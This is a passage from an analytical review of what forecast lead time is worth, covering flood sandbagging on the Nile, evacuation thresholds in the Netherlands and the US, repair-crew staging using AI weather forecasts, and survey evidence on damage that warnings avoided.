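Bischiniotis and colleagues did their sandbag calculations for a much larger and slower river, the Victoria Nile at Akokoro in Uganda, where there were catastrophic floods in 2007 and 2012. They used forecasts from the Global Flood Awareness System, which runs 51 simulations of river flow up to 15 days ahead, and tested warnings at probabilities of 30%, 60% and 90%.

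With sandbags alone, the best lead time for starting work against small and medium floods was close to the time needed to enclose the whole area. A large flood needs a much higher wall, which would take 15 days to build. For small floods, acting early reduced accuracy only slightly, because the number of hits usually stayed the same at lead times of up to four days and fell only beyond that.

They then added a cheap first step. If the forecast 14 days ahead was above a threshold, the agency spent a fixed share of its budget on training volunteers, which took one day. Training protected nothing by itself, but it reduced the cost of placing each sandbag and let people place more of them per day. A later forecast then decided whether to build the ring. The effect depended on the size of the flood:

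| Flood size | Number in the record | Best lead time for sandbags alone | Best lead time with training | Main benefit of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 | 4–5 days | 4–5 days | Cheaper sandbagging |
| Medium | 16 | 7 days | 6 days | A day longer to wait for a better forecast |
| Large | 12 | 10 days | 10 days | More protection from a limited budget |

The forecasts 14 days ahead were poor. With a threshold of 90%, they predicted only four of the twelve large floods. They were still useful for starting the training, because a miss left the agency no worse off than having no early step. It kept its whole budget and could still build the ring when a later forecast predicted the flood. A false alarm wasted only the training, unless the later forecast was wrong too.

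The early forecast can therefore miss most floods and still be worth using, provided enough of its warnings are right. If training costs 1 and increases the saving from sandbags by 10 in a real flood, it is worth its cost when more than one early warning in ten leads to sandbagging before a flood. Predicting more of the floods would raise the total benefit.

The size of the gain is uncertain. Bischiniotis and colleagues compared the best and worst of nine pairs of thresholds for the two-step plan with a single 90% threshold for sandbags alone, so the two-step plan had more chances to do well. For medium floods, the worst pair did worse than sandbags alone at lead times of seven days or more, so an agency that chose its thresholds badly could lose by adding the early step.

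The forecasts may also look better than they would in practice. The study had no separate measurements of the river, so it judged each forecast against the model's own estimate of the flow on the day. A sandbag ring lasted 30 days, and a flood at any time in that period counted as a hit. If the water was still high after 30 days, the study counted a new flood. The river was above the small-flood level on about 560 days, an average of 27 days for each of the 21 floods, so some of the floods counted as new were already under way when the forecast came out, which made them easy to predict.

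*An Economic Impact Assessment of the Use of Earth Observation Information* (2025) studies seasonal flood forecasts in the United States, which extend even further ahead. It estimates the value of two adjustments to the standard river forecasts and concludes that better forecasts would help people decide on flood protection earlier. As on the Nile, a forecast too vague to justify an expensive response may be good enough to start preparing.

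### Better forecasts or a better response

The Scottish and Ugandan records contain too few floods to separate the effects of forecast accuracy, lead time and response. *A Monte Carlo Simulation Study of the Factors Influencing the Performance* (Duque Yaguache, 2020) used artificial floods instead. The simulation draws pairs of flood peaks and forecasts with a chosen correlation between them. For each pair, it determines whether to issue a warning, calculates which houses the forecast and actual floods would reach, and adds up the damage and the cost of responding. Each experiment on the reliability of warnings used 30 sets of 10,000 pairs. The statistics for the basic case came from the River Wansbeck near Morpeth, in northern England.

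The correlation was 0.85 at a lead time of six hours, which is how long rain took to reach the site. It fell slowly up to six hours and twice as fast at longer lead times, when forecasts must rely on predicted rain. Duque Yaguache chose this pattern by judgement, so the simulation can show the effects of such a decline but not how fast real forecasts get worse with lead time.

In the simulation, warnings looked less reliable when measured by houses instead of floods. With single-value forecasts, 68% of floods came with a warning, but only 60% of flooded houses did. With the best probability threshold, these shares rose to 83% and 80%, but false alarms also increased. No flood followed 44% of warnings, and 57% of the houses that received a warning stayed dry.

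The difference arises because a forecast can correctly predict a flood but get its size wrong. If the flood is larger than predicted, some flooded households get no warning. If it is smaller, some households pay to protect homes that stay dry. Duque Yaguache criticises Verkade and Werner for leaving out these errors, which reduce the benefit of warnings.

In the economic simulations, the benefit was greatest at an intermediate lead time, as it was on the White Cart. The benefit depended most on how well the protective action performed. That ranking comes from changing one factor at a time, so it depends partly on the range tested for each factor.

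For the White Cart, five-hour single-value forecasts save £19,200 a year at a cost-loss ratio of 0.2, and perfect forecasts would save £35,800. Both figures assume that people achieve half of what a fully effective response could. If they achieved all of it with the existing forecasts, the saving would be £38,400, even if the cost of responding also doubled. The two improvements have similar value, though neither is fully achievable, so an agency should compare what each would cost. Forecasters would have to make part of the improvement in response, because the factor of one half includes the chance that a forecast arrives in time.

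In the simulations, the number of false alarms does not affect how well people respond, though people may stop responding if too many warnings are wrong. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* includes this loss of trust, along with losses that build up over repeated events. It compares ECMWF's physics-based and data-driven forecasts for cities exposed to weather hazards. The value of the forecasts depended heavily on the assumptions about compounding losses.

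Duque Yaguache also simulated a low-lying district of Nanjing, China, where pumps can't keep up with the runoff from the heaviest storms. Operators can use a 24-hour rain forecast to lower the water in the district's canals before a storm, which makes room for the runoff. Probability forecasts considerably improved the results, measured by the area under water and the cost of pumping. Pumping early wastes money if the storm doesn't come, but operators can't make room once the runoff exceeds the capacity of the pumps.

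### Evacuating people behind dikes

Evacuation needs even more lead time, and its main benefit is saving lives. Kolen and van Gelder (2018), in *Risk-Based Decision-Making for Evacuation in Case of Imminent Threat of Flooding*, apply the cost-loss rule to an evacuation of the western Netherlands before a coastal flood. They put a value on each death, as the Dutch government does when it decides how strong to make its dikes. The action threshold is then

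(cost of evacuating + value of lives lost in the evacuation) / (property saved + value of lives saved).

They assume that an evacuation would stop half the Dutch economy for a week, at a cost of €6 billion, and would cause 25 deaths, for example in traffic accidents and among hospital patients. They count each death as a loss of €6.7 million. They don't know how much property people could save by taking it with them, so they use a high estimate of €12 billion and a low one of €12 million.

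| Deaths that evacuation would prevent | Threshold, counting only deaths | Threshold, high property saving | Threshold, low property saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 0.4% | 12% | 15% |
| 2,000 | 1.3% | 24% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 33% | 92% |
| 500 | 5% | 40% | Never |
| 100 | 25% | 49% | Never |

As the flood gets closer, fewer people can leave in time, so the probability needed to justify an evacuation rises. An official who could save 6,000 people today should evacuate at a probability of 12% to 15%. If only 1,000 could still get out tomorrow, the probability would have to be at least 33%, and perhaps as high as 92%.

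The table also shows how much the threshold for evacuating depends on what officials count. An official who considers only deaths should evacuate at very low probabilities, because the evacuation itself kills few people. But the estimate of 25 deaths is uncertain. Kolen and van Gelder note that an evacuation before Hurricane Rita in 2005 led to about 100 deaths in the Houston area. With 100 deaths instead of 25, the threshold for an evacuation that would save 6,000 people would rise from 0.4% to 1.7% if only deaths count, and from 12% to 13% if money counts too.

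Kolen and van Gelder compared their rule with the decisions officials made in Waterproef, the largest flood exercise ever held in the Netherlands. The water authorities put the chance of a flood at 40% to 45%. Other advisers estimated that a flood would kill 10,000 people without an evacuation and 2,000 with one. The officials decided to wait until the next day to order a full evacuation. According to the rule, they should have ordered it at any probability above 9% to 12%.

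For the rule to justify not evacuating at 40%, the evacuation would have to cost €21 billion to €26 billion, or each life would have to be valued at only €0.4 million to €1.9 million. The officials had no estimate of the cost. Kolen and van Gelder suggest that this, together with a strong sense that an evacuation would be hugely disruptive, may have led the officials to wait for better information.

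This comparison is unfair to the officials, because the rule compares evacuating now with never evacuating, and they had only postponed the decision. Waiting can be right if the next forecast will be much better and most people can still leave. In the most favourable case, the next day's forecast would settle whether the flood was coming. At a flood probability of 40%, waiting would then have a 60% chance of avoiding an unnecessary €6 billion evacuation, an average saving of €3.6 billion. Each additional death from the delay, valued at €6.7 million, would occur only if the flood came, so its average cost would be €2.7 million. Leaving property aside, waiting would therefore be better only if a flood killed fewer than about 1,300 of the 8,000 people whom evacuating now would have saved. If the next forecast would still leave some doubt, the acceptable number of additional deaths would be even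 smaller.

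## Storm evacuations and repair crews tested on past forecasts

When a hurricane approaches the US coast, officials can order an evacuation now or wait for a better forecast. Waiting is safe only while there is still time to get everyone out, which can take more than a day for a large coastal city.

### Clearance time

The clearance time is how long it takes to set up traffic controls, start the evacuation and clear the last vehicles from the routes. According to Kim and Bickel's *Roads or Radar*, planners add to this the pre-landfall hazard time, the hours before landfall when conditions are already dangerous. The sum is the lead time an evacuation requires, not counting the time officials need to decide.

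Planners use traffic models to estimate clearance times for storms of different strengths. The main unknown is how many residents will leave and how quickly. An article in The Conversation gives worst-case clearance times for South Carolina of 29 hours around Myrtle Beach and 35 hours for the Charleston region, assuming a major hurricane, many tourists and a slow response. If conditions became dangerous ten hours before landfall, Charleston's officials would have to order the evacuation at least 45 hours before landfall.

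Masters (2010), in *NHC increases hurricane forecast lead times*, reports that the US National Hurricane Center began that year to issue hurricane warnings 36 hours ahead instead of 24, and the less certain hurricane watches 48 hours ahead instead of 36. Better forecasts of storm tracks made the change possible. But a worst-case evacuation of Charleston would take nearly all of the 36 hours, so officials there may have to act on a watch rather than wait for a warning.

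### Why most evacuations are false alarms

Two or three days ahead, the area a hurricane might hit is much larger than the area it will hit. In 2007, the National Hurricane Center drew circles around its forecast positions, each with a two-thirds chance of containing the storm's centre. According to a later version of Kim and Bickel's work, the circle was about 660 km wide at 72 hours, 460 km at 48 hours and 260 km at 24 hours.

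In *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty*, Regnier (2008) used a model of storm motion based on past Atlantic hurricanes to calculate how often uncertainty about a storm's track leads to unnecessary evacuations. With typical clearance times, officials who accept at most a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes must expect at least 76% of their evacuations to be false alarms, and over 90% in some places.

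Evacuating can be worthwhile even when most evacuations are false alarms. If every evacuation costs the same and every necessary one avoids the same loss, a policy under which 76% of evacuations are false alarms saves money on average as long as an evacuation costs less than 24% of the avoidable loss. With 90% false alarms, the limit is 10%. However, some of the evacuations needed to keep misses below 10% will be for storms with a much lower strike probability than average, and these may cost more than they save even if the policy as a whole saves money. An official who starts by setting a maximum miss rate has therefore made a judgement about costs and losses, perhaps without noticing.

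Regnier estimated that cutting the decision lead time from 72 to 48 hours for major population centres could save an average of hundreds of millions of dollars a year in evacuation costs, though the savings vary widely by place. According to Kim and Bickel, this estimate is for the region around each city and assumes that officials evacuate 460 miles of coast. If evacuating a mile cost $1 million, each evacuation would cost $460 million, so saving $200 million a year would mean about one fewer unnecessary evacuation every two years.

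The 76% figure is probably too high for today's forecasts because it comes from a model of past storm tracks, and track forecasts have since improved. An atmospheric scientist writes in The Maritime Executive that recent 96-hour track forecasts are, on average, about as accurate as 24-hour forecasts were in the early 1990s.

Needing less time to evacuate still reduces false alarms with newer forecasts. In *What Is Six Hours Worth?* (2020), Regnier examined the National Hurricane Center's forecasts from the 2014 to 2018 seasons and found that, for decisions 48 to 72 hours ahead, each six-hour cut in the required lead time can lower the false alarm rate by more than 10% in some regions. If 80% of a city's evacuations were false alarms and each cut reduced this share by a tenth, four cuts, from 72 to 48 hours, would bring it down to about 52%. The city would then have roughly one unnecessary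 evacuation for every necessary one, instead of four.

### Giving the order later without evacuating faster

A region gets this benefit only if it can evacuate in less time. Lowe, Evans and Young (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Hurricane Evacuation Casualties and Costs in Florida*, simulated more than 400,000 evacuations of the Florida coast and varied how early officials ordered them. Earlier orders reduced the average cost of casualties because more of the affected households left. The combined cost of evacuation and casualties rose by at most a few percent.

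Regnier's large savings from shorter lead times don't contradict this, because they cover only the cost of evacuating. They are what a region would gain if it could start later and still protect the same people. An official who gives the order 24 hours later, with the same roads and residents, will have fewer false alarms but leave more people in danger. The simulations suggest that in Florida, waiting would save little money compared with the total cost.

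Lowe and colleagues also found that better track forecasts lowered the average total cost but could increase casualties if officials evacuated too short a stretch of coast. The best policy was to evacuate about 250 km beyond each side of the forecast cone, the area where the storm's centre will probably stay. Evacuating more of the coast hardly reduced casualties further.

### Faster evacuation or better forecasts

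Kim and Bickel built their model to compare spending on evacuation routes with spending on forecasts. At each six-hour step, an official can evacuate, ignore the storm or pay a small amount to wait for the next forecast. Kim and Bickel find the best choice by backward induction. In the 2007 version, the storm arrives after 30 steps. Evacuating costs 1 no matter when it starts, and a strike without an evacuation causes a loss of 5.

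At the original evacuation speed, waiting can be the best choice until 72 hours before the storm arrives. At twice that speed, it can be best until 48 hours before. Kim and Bickel's formula for the loss implies that evacuating 72 hours ahead at the original speed avoids about 74% of the loss, while evacuating 48 hours ahead at double speed avoids all of it. Doubling the speed therefore lets the official see four more forecasts and still protect people better.

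The first increases in evacuation speed save the most time. Full protection takes 180 hours at the original speed, 94 hours if evacuation is 20% faster and 38 hours if it is twice as fast. Going from 1.8 to 2 times the original speed saves only about seven hours. This pattern depends on the effectiveness curve that Kim and Bickel chose, in which the last 17% of the protection takes more than three days at the original speed. A real city might have a very different curve.

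The later version lets the forecasts improve as well. The example starts with a 15% chance that a hurricane in the weakest category will strike. The table shows how much each improvement reduces the expected total expense. A 30% improvement in evacuation speed means the same evacuation takes 30% less time, and a 30% better track forecast means the circle of likely positions has a 30% smaller radius.

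| What improves | By 10% | By 30% | By 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuation speed | 3.6% | 11.9% | 20.1% |
| Track forecasts | 0.9% | 3.4% | 7.4% |
| Intensity forecasts | 0.5% | 2.0% | 4.5% |

Perfect knowledge of whether the storm will strike would reduce the expense by 70%, compared with 47% for an instantaneous evacuation, even though faster evacuation looks far better than improved forecasts among the smaller improvements in the table. In theory the two can be worth the same, because someone who can evacuate instantly can wait until the strike is certain. They probably differ here because the official's last chance to act comes one step before the storm arrives, when the forecast is still uncertain.

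Kim and Bickel warn against concluding from this example that roads are the better investment. Cutting evacuation time by 10% may be much harder or more expensive than cutting forecast errors by 10%, and the model doesn't include the price of either.

A moderate improvement in forecasts can also be worth a lot to users who are close to their action threshold. Kim and Bickel cite a 2004 study by Considine and colleagues of oil and gas producers in the Gulf of Mexico, who evacuate drilling rigs before hurricanes. The 48-hour forecasts of the 1990s were worth about $8 million a year to these producers. Making the forecasts 50% more accurate would have added more than $15 million a year. Considine and colleagues assumed that this improvement would raise the chance of a strike, when one was forecast, from 30% to 60%. Evacuating a rig and stopping production is expensive, so a 30% chance may often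 have been too low to justify evacuating.

*The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts* (Molina and Rudik, 2024) covers all the hurricanes that made landfall in the United States between 2005 and 2022. It estimates that improvements in forecasts since 2007 have reduced total hurricane costs by 23%, an average of $2 billion per hurricane. The average saving from one hurricane is far more than the country spends each year on all federal weather forecasting. This is strong evidence that past investment in forecasts was worthwhile, but it doesn't show whether the next dollar would save more if spent on forecasts or on roads.

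### Adding injuries to the calculation

Many cost-loss studies count only property. In *Assessing economic value of skilled tropical cyclone forecasts at sites*, Gulati, Sampson and colleagues (2026) estimated what forecasts save when injuries are counted too, using US military bases as test cases. Their work builds on a 2021 model. In *Comprehensive Economic Value of Skilled Tropical Cyclone Conditions of Readiness*, Gulati and Sampson (2024) describe extending that model to injuries and other human factors.

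According to FIU News' *What's an accurate hurricane forecast worth?* (2026), the new model also includes evacuation costs and the long-term effects of forecast errors, such as lost public trust. The average injury costs $133,066. Compared with a no-skill forecast, a skilled one saves from about $200,000 per storm at smaller bases to more than $70 million at larger ones.

Counting injuries lowers the action threshold if acting prevents them. Suppose preparing a small base costs $100,000 and avoids $500,000 of damage, so the threshold is 20%. If preparing also prevents three injuries, the avoidable loss rises to about $900,000 and the threshold falls to 11%. The effect is probably much smaller at the largest bases, where a saving of $70 million equals the value of preventing more than 500 injuries. Most of that saving probably comes from protecting ships, aircraft and buildings.

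The savings also depend on what a base would do without skilled forecasts. As with relative economic value, the fairest baseline is whichever is cheaper, preparing for every storm that comes near or never preparing.

### When to request repair crews

Before a large storm, power companies ask other companies to send extra repair crews, which can cost a large company tens of millions of dollars a day. The companies agree on rates in advance, so a late request doesn't cost more per crew, but other companies may have already taken many of the crews. The crews must also know where to go before they set off, because those coming from far away are hard to redirect.

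In *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment*, published in October 2026, Golkar and colleagues tested how early companies should make these requests. They used forecasts from two AI weather models, GraphCast and FourCastNet, to predict power outages in 2,491 US counties. An outage counted if it affected at least 5% of a county's homes for at least 24 hours. They trained their outage model on data from 2022, tuned it on data from 2023 and tested it on data from 2024.

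For each six-hour period, the model ranked the counties by their chance of an outage. Golkar and colleagues assumed that companies would stage crews (place them in advance) in the 10% of counties with the highest chance, then calculated what share of the outages happened there. Staging is meant for large storms, so the main results cover the 72 periods with the worst outages, a tenth of the total. The table shows the shares for different lead times and numbers of crews.

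| Lead time | All requested crews | 80% of crews | 60% of crews | 40% of crews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 0.356 | 0.308 | 0.258 | 0.204 |
| 48 hours | 0.327 | 0.285 | 0.240 | 0.187 |
| 72 hours | 0.316 | 0.279 | 0.241 | 0.176 |
| 120 hours | 0.238 | 0.198 | 0.158 | 0.116 |

A company that chose counties only by their past outages would reach a share of about 0.19 with all its crews. With perfect foresight, it would reach 0.89. Forecasts made one day ahead achieve 23% of this possible improvement, and those made five days ahead achieve only 6%.

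This decline is much steeper than the one-fifth fall in peak relative economic value over the same four days. That measure covers every county and period, including many with routine outages, so the shares in the table are a better guide for large storms. Based on those shares, five-day forecasts appear to add little to a company's own records.

Based on the table, about 59% of the requested crews at 72 hours would cover the same share of outages as all of them at 120 hours. A company should therefore wait from 120 hours to 72 unless it expects to lose about four crews in ten by waiting. Waiting from 72 hours to 24 improves the forecast less, and a company would then need about 83% of the crews to match the 0.316 share that all of them cover at 72 hours.

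The 83% figure applies if the crews a company fails to get are those for the lowest-ranked counties, where it needs them least. If it lost crews at random, it would need 89%. But the calculation leaves out a saving from waiting. If crews arrive soon after the request, a company that asks three days ahead may have to pay them for two extra days before the storm.

### Only 18 storm weeks

The 95% interval for the 83% figure runs from 63% to 100%. If the true figure were 63%, waiting until the last day would be worthwhile even for a company that lost a third of its crews, but at 100% it wouldn't be worthwhile for a company that lost any crews.

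The range is wide because the 72 periods come from only 18 storm weeks. If a forecast puts a storm too far east, it will probably be wrong for several periods in a row, so those periods are not independent tests. To allow for this, Golkar and colleagues repeatedly drew whole storm weeks at random and recalculated the results each time. Drawing single periods instead would have made the intervals about three times narrower. They caution that even their intervals are probably too narrow because there are so few weeks.

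The share of outages covered is still fairly clearly higher at three days than at five, by 0.079 (interval 0.036 to 0.120). The difference between one day and three is 0.040 (interval −0.006 to 0.102), so waiting the last two days may bring no benefit.

All 18 weeks also come from 2024, an unusually active hurricane season. Hurricane Helene accounts for ten of the 14 periods in which tropical storms caused most of the outages. For Helene, the share fell from 0.475 with a three-day forecast to 0.187 with a five-day forecast, because crews were placed along the storm's path through the southern Appalachians under the three-day forecast but scattered under the five-day one. Another hurricane could show a different pattern.

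Choosing the worst periods with hindsight doesn't seem to have affected the results much. When Golkar and colleagues used the periods their model would have picked in advance, the shares changed by less than 0.03 at every lead time.

### Counting only new outages

Many of the outages in these periods had begun long before. Helene left Buncombe County, North Carolina, with an outage of 420 hours, or more than 17 days. For a period ten days into that outage, a request made "24 hours ahead" would go out on day nine. By then the company would know which counties had no power, and a better forecast of the next day's weather would hardly help. Including such periods understates the benefit of waiting for a later forecast before a storm.

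Golkar and colleagues therefore repeated the test with only the counties whose outages had begun within the previous 24 hours. The share fell from 0.506 at one day ahead to 0.431 at three and 0.347 at five. The difference between one day and three was now 0.075, with an interval from 0.030 to 0.121. The difference was also clear when they left out tropical storms and counted all outages in the other 57 periods.

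The main result includes all outages, to avoid assuming which ones the crews can affect. But new outages are closer to what a company deciding before a storm needs to predict. On this measure, waiting from three days ahead to one day ahead does improve the choice of counties. Using new outages also slightly lowers the share of crews a company must still have to justify waiting, from 89% to 85% if it loses crews at random.

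Both measures weight every county equally, so an outage that affects half the homes in a small rural county counts as much as one that affects half the homes in Houston. Committing too early loses more coverage when the study counts customers instead. The counties chosen three days ahead had 30% of all the customer-hours without power, while those chosen five days ahead had 18%. Committing at five days rather than three therefore covers about 40% fewer customer-hours, although the main measure falls by only 25%.

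### Better predictions, but no clear gain for the decision

Golkar and colleagues also tried adding information about the land, such as tree cover, soil moisture and snow. Wet soil makes trees easier to uproot, and snow weighs down power lines. The added information improved the model's skill at predicting outages one day ahead by 17.5%. But the share of outages in the chosen counties rose by only 0.028 (interval −0.003 to 0.069) at one day, and it fell by 0.024 at five days. None of these changes was statistically significant.

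One reason is that the skill score covers the ranking of all counties, while the decision depends only on which ones are in the top 10%. Moving a county from 1,500th place to 2,000th can improve the score, but no company would have sent crews there either way. Another reason is that tree cover, the most influential part of the land information, hardly changes from year to year, so it helps show which counties are prone to outages but not which ones the next storm will hit.

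The other reason is that 72 periods are too few to measure a small gain. Without the land information, the share one day ahead was about 0.33, so the upper end of the interval would be an improvement of about 21%. The study therefore can't rule out that the decision improved as much as the predictions did, but it does show that a company shouldn't assume so.

The land information can also make tests of lead times on past data misleading. Rainfall over the previous three days is a useful predictor, but only if the three days end when the forecast is issued. If they end at the time the forecast is for, the model's inputs include part of the storm it is supposed to predict. When Golkar and colleagues made this mistake on purpose, the land information alone seemed to predict outages five days ahead better than the weather forecasts did. With the correct timing, its skill fell by more than half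 and was well below that of the weather forecasts. The mistake inflated skill more at long lead times, so it would make early action look better than it is.

### Crews shorten outages but don't prevent them

Repair crews staged before a storm can restore power sooner, but they can't stop trees from falling on power lines, so even a correct request for crews leaves a large loss. The effectiveness of staging is the fraction of outage time it removes. The outage records don't show this fraction, so Golkar and colleagues tried values from 10% to 50%.

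If staged crews cut outage time by 25%, requesting them three days ahead would help counties with 30% of the customer-hours of outage and reduce the total by about 7%. That reduction would be worth $53.7 million if each megawatt-hour of lost supply costs customers $1,000, and staging would then pay if it cost less than $1,546 per county per day. This limit ranges from about $300 to $15,500, depending on how much the crews cut outage time and on the value of lost supply.

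The value of deciding at three days instead of five is just as uncertain. Under the same assumptions, it is $21.7 million for the 72 periods, but the full range is $4.3 million to $217 million. A company could narrow this range by using its own repair records to compare how long outages lasted after similar storms with and without crews already in place.

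## What warning time has saved in real disasters

The effectiveness curve in the White Cart calculation rested on assumptions about which belongings people could move in time. Testing such a curve requires records of what people saved in real disasters after warnings of different lengths.

Few records show how much warning time has saved in real disasters. Van Houtven's review, *Economic Value of Flood Forecasts and Early Warning Systems*, covers 66 articles and reports from 1970 to 2023. Almost half used expert judgement or surveys to estimate how well flood warnings prompt people to act and reduce damage. Van Houtven found limited evidence on the value of the damage avoided, especially for the United States.

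This uncertainty greatly affects estimates of what warnings are worth. Pappenberger and colleagues calculated in 2015 that each euro spent on the European Flood Awareness System brings between €4 and €409 in benefits. The biggest source of uncertainty was how much damage people avoid after a warning.

### Day's curve

The best-known curve for floods comes from a computer simulation. In *Flood Warning Benefit Evaluation*, Day (1970) estimated what warnings could save in urban homes along the Susquehanna River and its tributaries in the eastern United States. The US Army Corps of Engineers had already estimated the damage to each type of house at each water depth, from data on about 200 homes in another river basin. Day subtracted the damage to belongings that residents could move. They would move everything movable with more than 24 hours' warning, but only part of it with 12 to 24 hours.

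| Warning time | Damage avoided per year | Share of no-warning damage | Cost of moving and returning | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 24 hours | $678,000 | 22% | $128,000 | $550,000 |
| More than 24 hours | $918,000 | 30% | $173,000 | $745,000 |

These results assume that every household responds. Day chose which items people would save and had no field data on the cost of moving them. Day also simulated a limited response for four communities, with 25% to 75% of homeowners acting, depending on how often floods reached them. In Milton, the town that Krzysztofowicz later studied, the limited response lowered the share of damage avoided from 33% to 21%.

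The share also varied by place. With more than 24 hours' warning, it ranged from 25% to 42% across the main parts of the basin but was zero in the town of Carbondale. Floods there mostly seeped into basements, and residents had already removed many of their belongings for good, so people who are flooded often may have little left to save when a warning comes.

The curve that later analysts attribute to Day gives a reduction of about 10% with 4 hours' warning and 22% with 12. Day's simulations of moving belongings didn't cover warnings shorter than 12 hours, so they provide no support for the steepest part of the curve. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-2-540* (1996), a guide to flood warning systems, calls the curve generic and recommends a local one where possible. It suggests using Day's curve only to check that a claimed benefit isn't above a reasonable maximum.

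Analysts can also misread the curve by using the wrong warning time. Day measures a resident's warning time from when the warning arrives to when damage could begin, but the US Weather Bureau measured it from the release of the forecast to the flood peak. Suppose the bureau issues a forecast 12 hours before the peak, a household hears it two hours later, and water enters the house four hours before the peak. The household has six hours to act, so reading the curve at 12 hours would exaggerate the saving. Carsell, Pingel and Ford (2004), in *Quantifying the Benefit of a Flood Warning System*, attribute the benefit of a warning system to the extra time it gives people to protect themselves and their property. A system can add to this time through faster data collection, threat recognition or notification.

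### The claim that 24 hours' warning cuts damage by 30%

In 2019 the Global Commission on Adaptation, an international body that promoted preparation for climate change, said that 24 hours' warning of a storm can cut damage by 30%. Inside Climate News reported the figure at the time in *Benefits of Investing in Climate Adaptation Far Outweigh Costs, Commission Says*. *Climate Adaptation Summit*, from the United Nations' weather agency (WMO), repeats it for storms and heatwaves.

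The origin of the figure is unclear. Day's simulation gives the same percentage for a similar warning time, so it may be the source, but the match could be a coincidence. If Day is the source, the claim omits several important conditions. Day's 30% applies to floods in urban homes in one river basin, assumes that everyone responds, and leaves out the cost of responding, which would reduce the saving to about 25%. The simulation also doesn't apply to heatwaves, because moving furniture upstairs doesn't protect people from heat. Unless someone identifies a measurement behind it, 30% is a poor figure to use for e in a decision about storms or heat.

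### What flooded households in England and Wales saved

British researchers based their method on interviews with flooded households. Dennis Parker published an earlier version of Verkade and Werner's four-factor formula in 1991. Besides the share of households warned in time, it includes the shares that are available, are able to respond and respond effectively, which Parker set at 0.55, 0.75 and 0.70. The product of these three values is 0.29, so even if every household were warned in time, people would achieve less than a third of the possible saving.

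*Development of economic appraisal methods for flood management and coastal erosion protection* (Tunstall, Tapsell and Fernandez-Bilbao, 2006) tested the formula on 341 households flooded since 2000. On a checklist of about 100 household items, residents marked those they had saved and those the flood had damaged. The researchers then priced each item. Only 38% of the households had received any warning, official or informal.

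| Household | Average value saved |
|---|---|
| No warning | £1,552 |
| Less than 8 hours' warning | About £1,900 |
| At least 8 hours' warning | About £2,900 |

Households without a warning saved about two-thirds as much as those with one, because many acted on their own judgement when they saw the water rising. Compared with no warning, a short warning added only about £400 to the value saved, and a long one added about £1,400. For these households, L in the cost-loss model should be the loss that remains after a last-minute response, which is smaller than the loss from doing nothing.

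The official British method doesn't make this adjustment. It estimates that 52% of potential flood damage is to household contents and that people can move 41% of those contents, so they could avoid at most 21% of the total damage. Both percentages come from standard damage data. In the survey, 38% of households received a warning, and they saved 55% of their property at risk with less than eight hours' warning, or 71% with more. Multiplying these percentages gives a reduction in total damage of 4.5% for short warnings and 5.8% for long ones.

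These percentages include belongings that people would have saved without a warning. Tunstall and colleagues point out that the benefit of a warning could instead be measured as the difference between what warned and unwarned households saved. That difference was about a third of what warned households saved, so the reduction in damage would be only about 1.5% to 2%. Most households got no warning, which explains much of the shortfall from Day's 30%.

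The survey also found that households with someone who was ill, disabled, over 75 or living alone saved about the same share of their property as other households, although a fuller statistical analysis showed a small disadvantage. This finding contradicted one of Parker's factors, for which analysts had assumed that 15% to 25% of households couldn't move their belongings because of age, illness or disability.

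The money values are rough. Residents were recalling floods from up to four years earlier, and the total value at risk came to about half of what standard damage data suggest. The survey also left out cars and any damage that people prevented by keeping the water out. Warning time, flood experience and the other significant factors together explained only 12% to 13% of the variation in savings between households.

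### Knowing what to do with a warning

A larger set of interviews from Germany suggests that a warning alone may save little property. *Knowing What to Do Substantially Improves the Effectiveness of Flood Early Warning* (Kreibich, Hudson and Merz, 2021) uses 4,468 interviews with households that suffered losses in six floods between 2002 and 2013. It compares households that had at least an hour's warning with households that did not, matched on factors such as water depth, flood duration, past experience and earlier precautions. The table shows the average difference in losses, as a percentage of the value of the contents or the building.

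| What the household had | Contents | Building |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hour's warning | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| The same, with helpful information | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| The same, and knew what to do | 4 points lower | 2 points lower |

Losses averaged 21% of the value of the contents and 11% of the value of the building. People who knew what to do reduced both by roughly a fifth, saving about €3,800 on contents and €10,000 on the building. The result for contents is firmer because all five matching methods gave a significant reduction, compared with three for buildings.

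The action threshold can therefore differ greatly between neighbours. A response that costs €1,000 and avoids €13,800 of damage is worthwhile if the probability of a flood is above about 7%. A neighbour who spends the same amount without knowing what to do may prevent almost no damage, so the response would not be worth its cost even if the flood were certain.

However, people who knew what to do may have been better organised in ways the matching didn't capture, and Kreibich and colleagues acknowledge that some bias may remain. People who lost little may also be more likely to remember having known what to do. There is a bias in the opposite direction too, because the interviewers spoke only to households with losses and so missed anyone who used a warning to keep the water out completely. The study treats an hour's warning the same as several days' warning, so it can't show how savings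 rise with warning time.

Households that had taken many precautions beforehand were 29 percentage points more likely to know what to do, the strongest association found. Those that received helpful warning information were 27 points more likely to know, and those warned by an official source were 9 points more likely. Warning information may therefore help people who can use it, even though it had no clear effect on losses across all the households that received it.

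### Why people leave warning time unused

The British researchers also held group discussions with flooded residents, which help explain why an extra hour of warning often doesn't lead to an extra hour of protective work. One resident of Wraysbury, on the Thames, kept thinking the water must be about to stop rising and lost everything in the outbuildings. In Halstead, a resident who noticed the river rising at night spent time trying to get sandbags, which arrived too late. A Worcester resident who heard about a flood warning at work decided to finish the day first.

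Worcester residents who had been through several floods had routines that made them faster, and one resident could clear the house in under two hours. They wanted to know when the river would peak upstream at Bewdley, because it peaked at Worcester 24 hours later. General warnings for a long stretch of river were less useful, since a difference of a few inches could determine whether a house flooded. In the survey, households that found their warning very informative saved a larger share of their property.

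Organisations can also lose warning time. Weather services issued warnings one to two days before the floods of July 2021 in Germany and neighbouring countries, but these didn't always lead to the necessary action.

Surveys after US hurricanes have generally found that few households leave before an official evacuation order and that most leave in the daytime after it. If forecasts show a hurricane threatening a city 72 hours before it arrives and the order comes 36 hours before, most residents have lost half of the available time before they start to pack. Those who then wait for morning lose several more hours.

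Some of this delay is reasonable, since each household can get a better forecast by waiting. But when thousands of households wait for the same signal, they all leave at once and everyone takes longer to get out. A household that plans for normal traffic will therefore underestimate how early it needs to leave.

### Tornado warnings longer than 15 minutes

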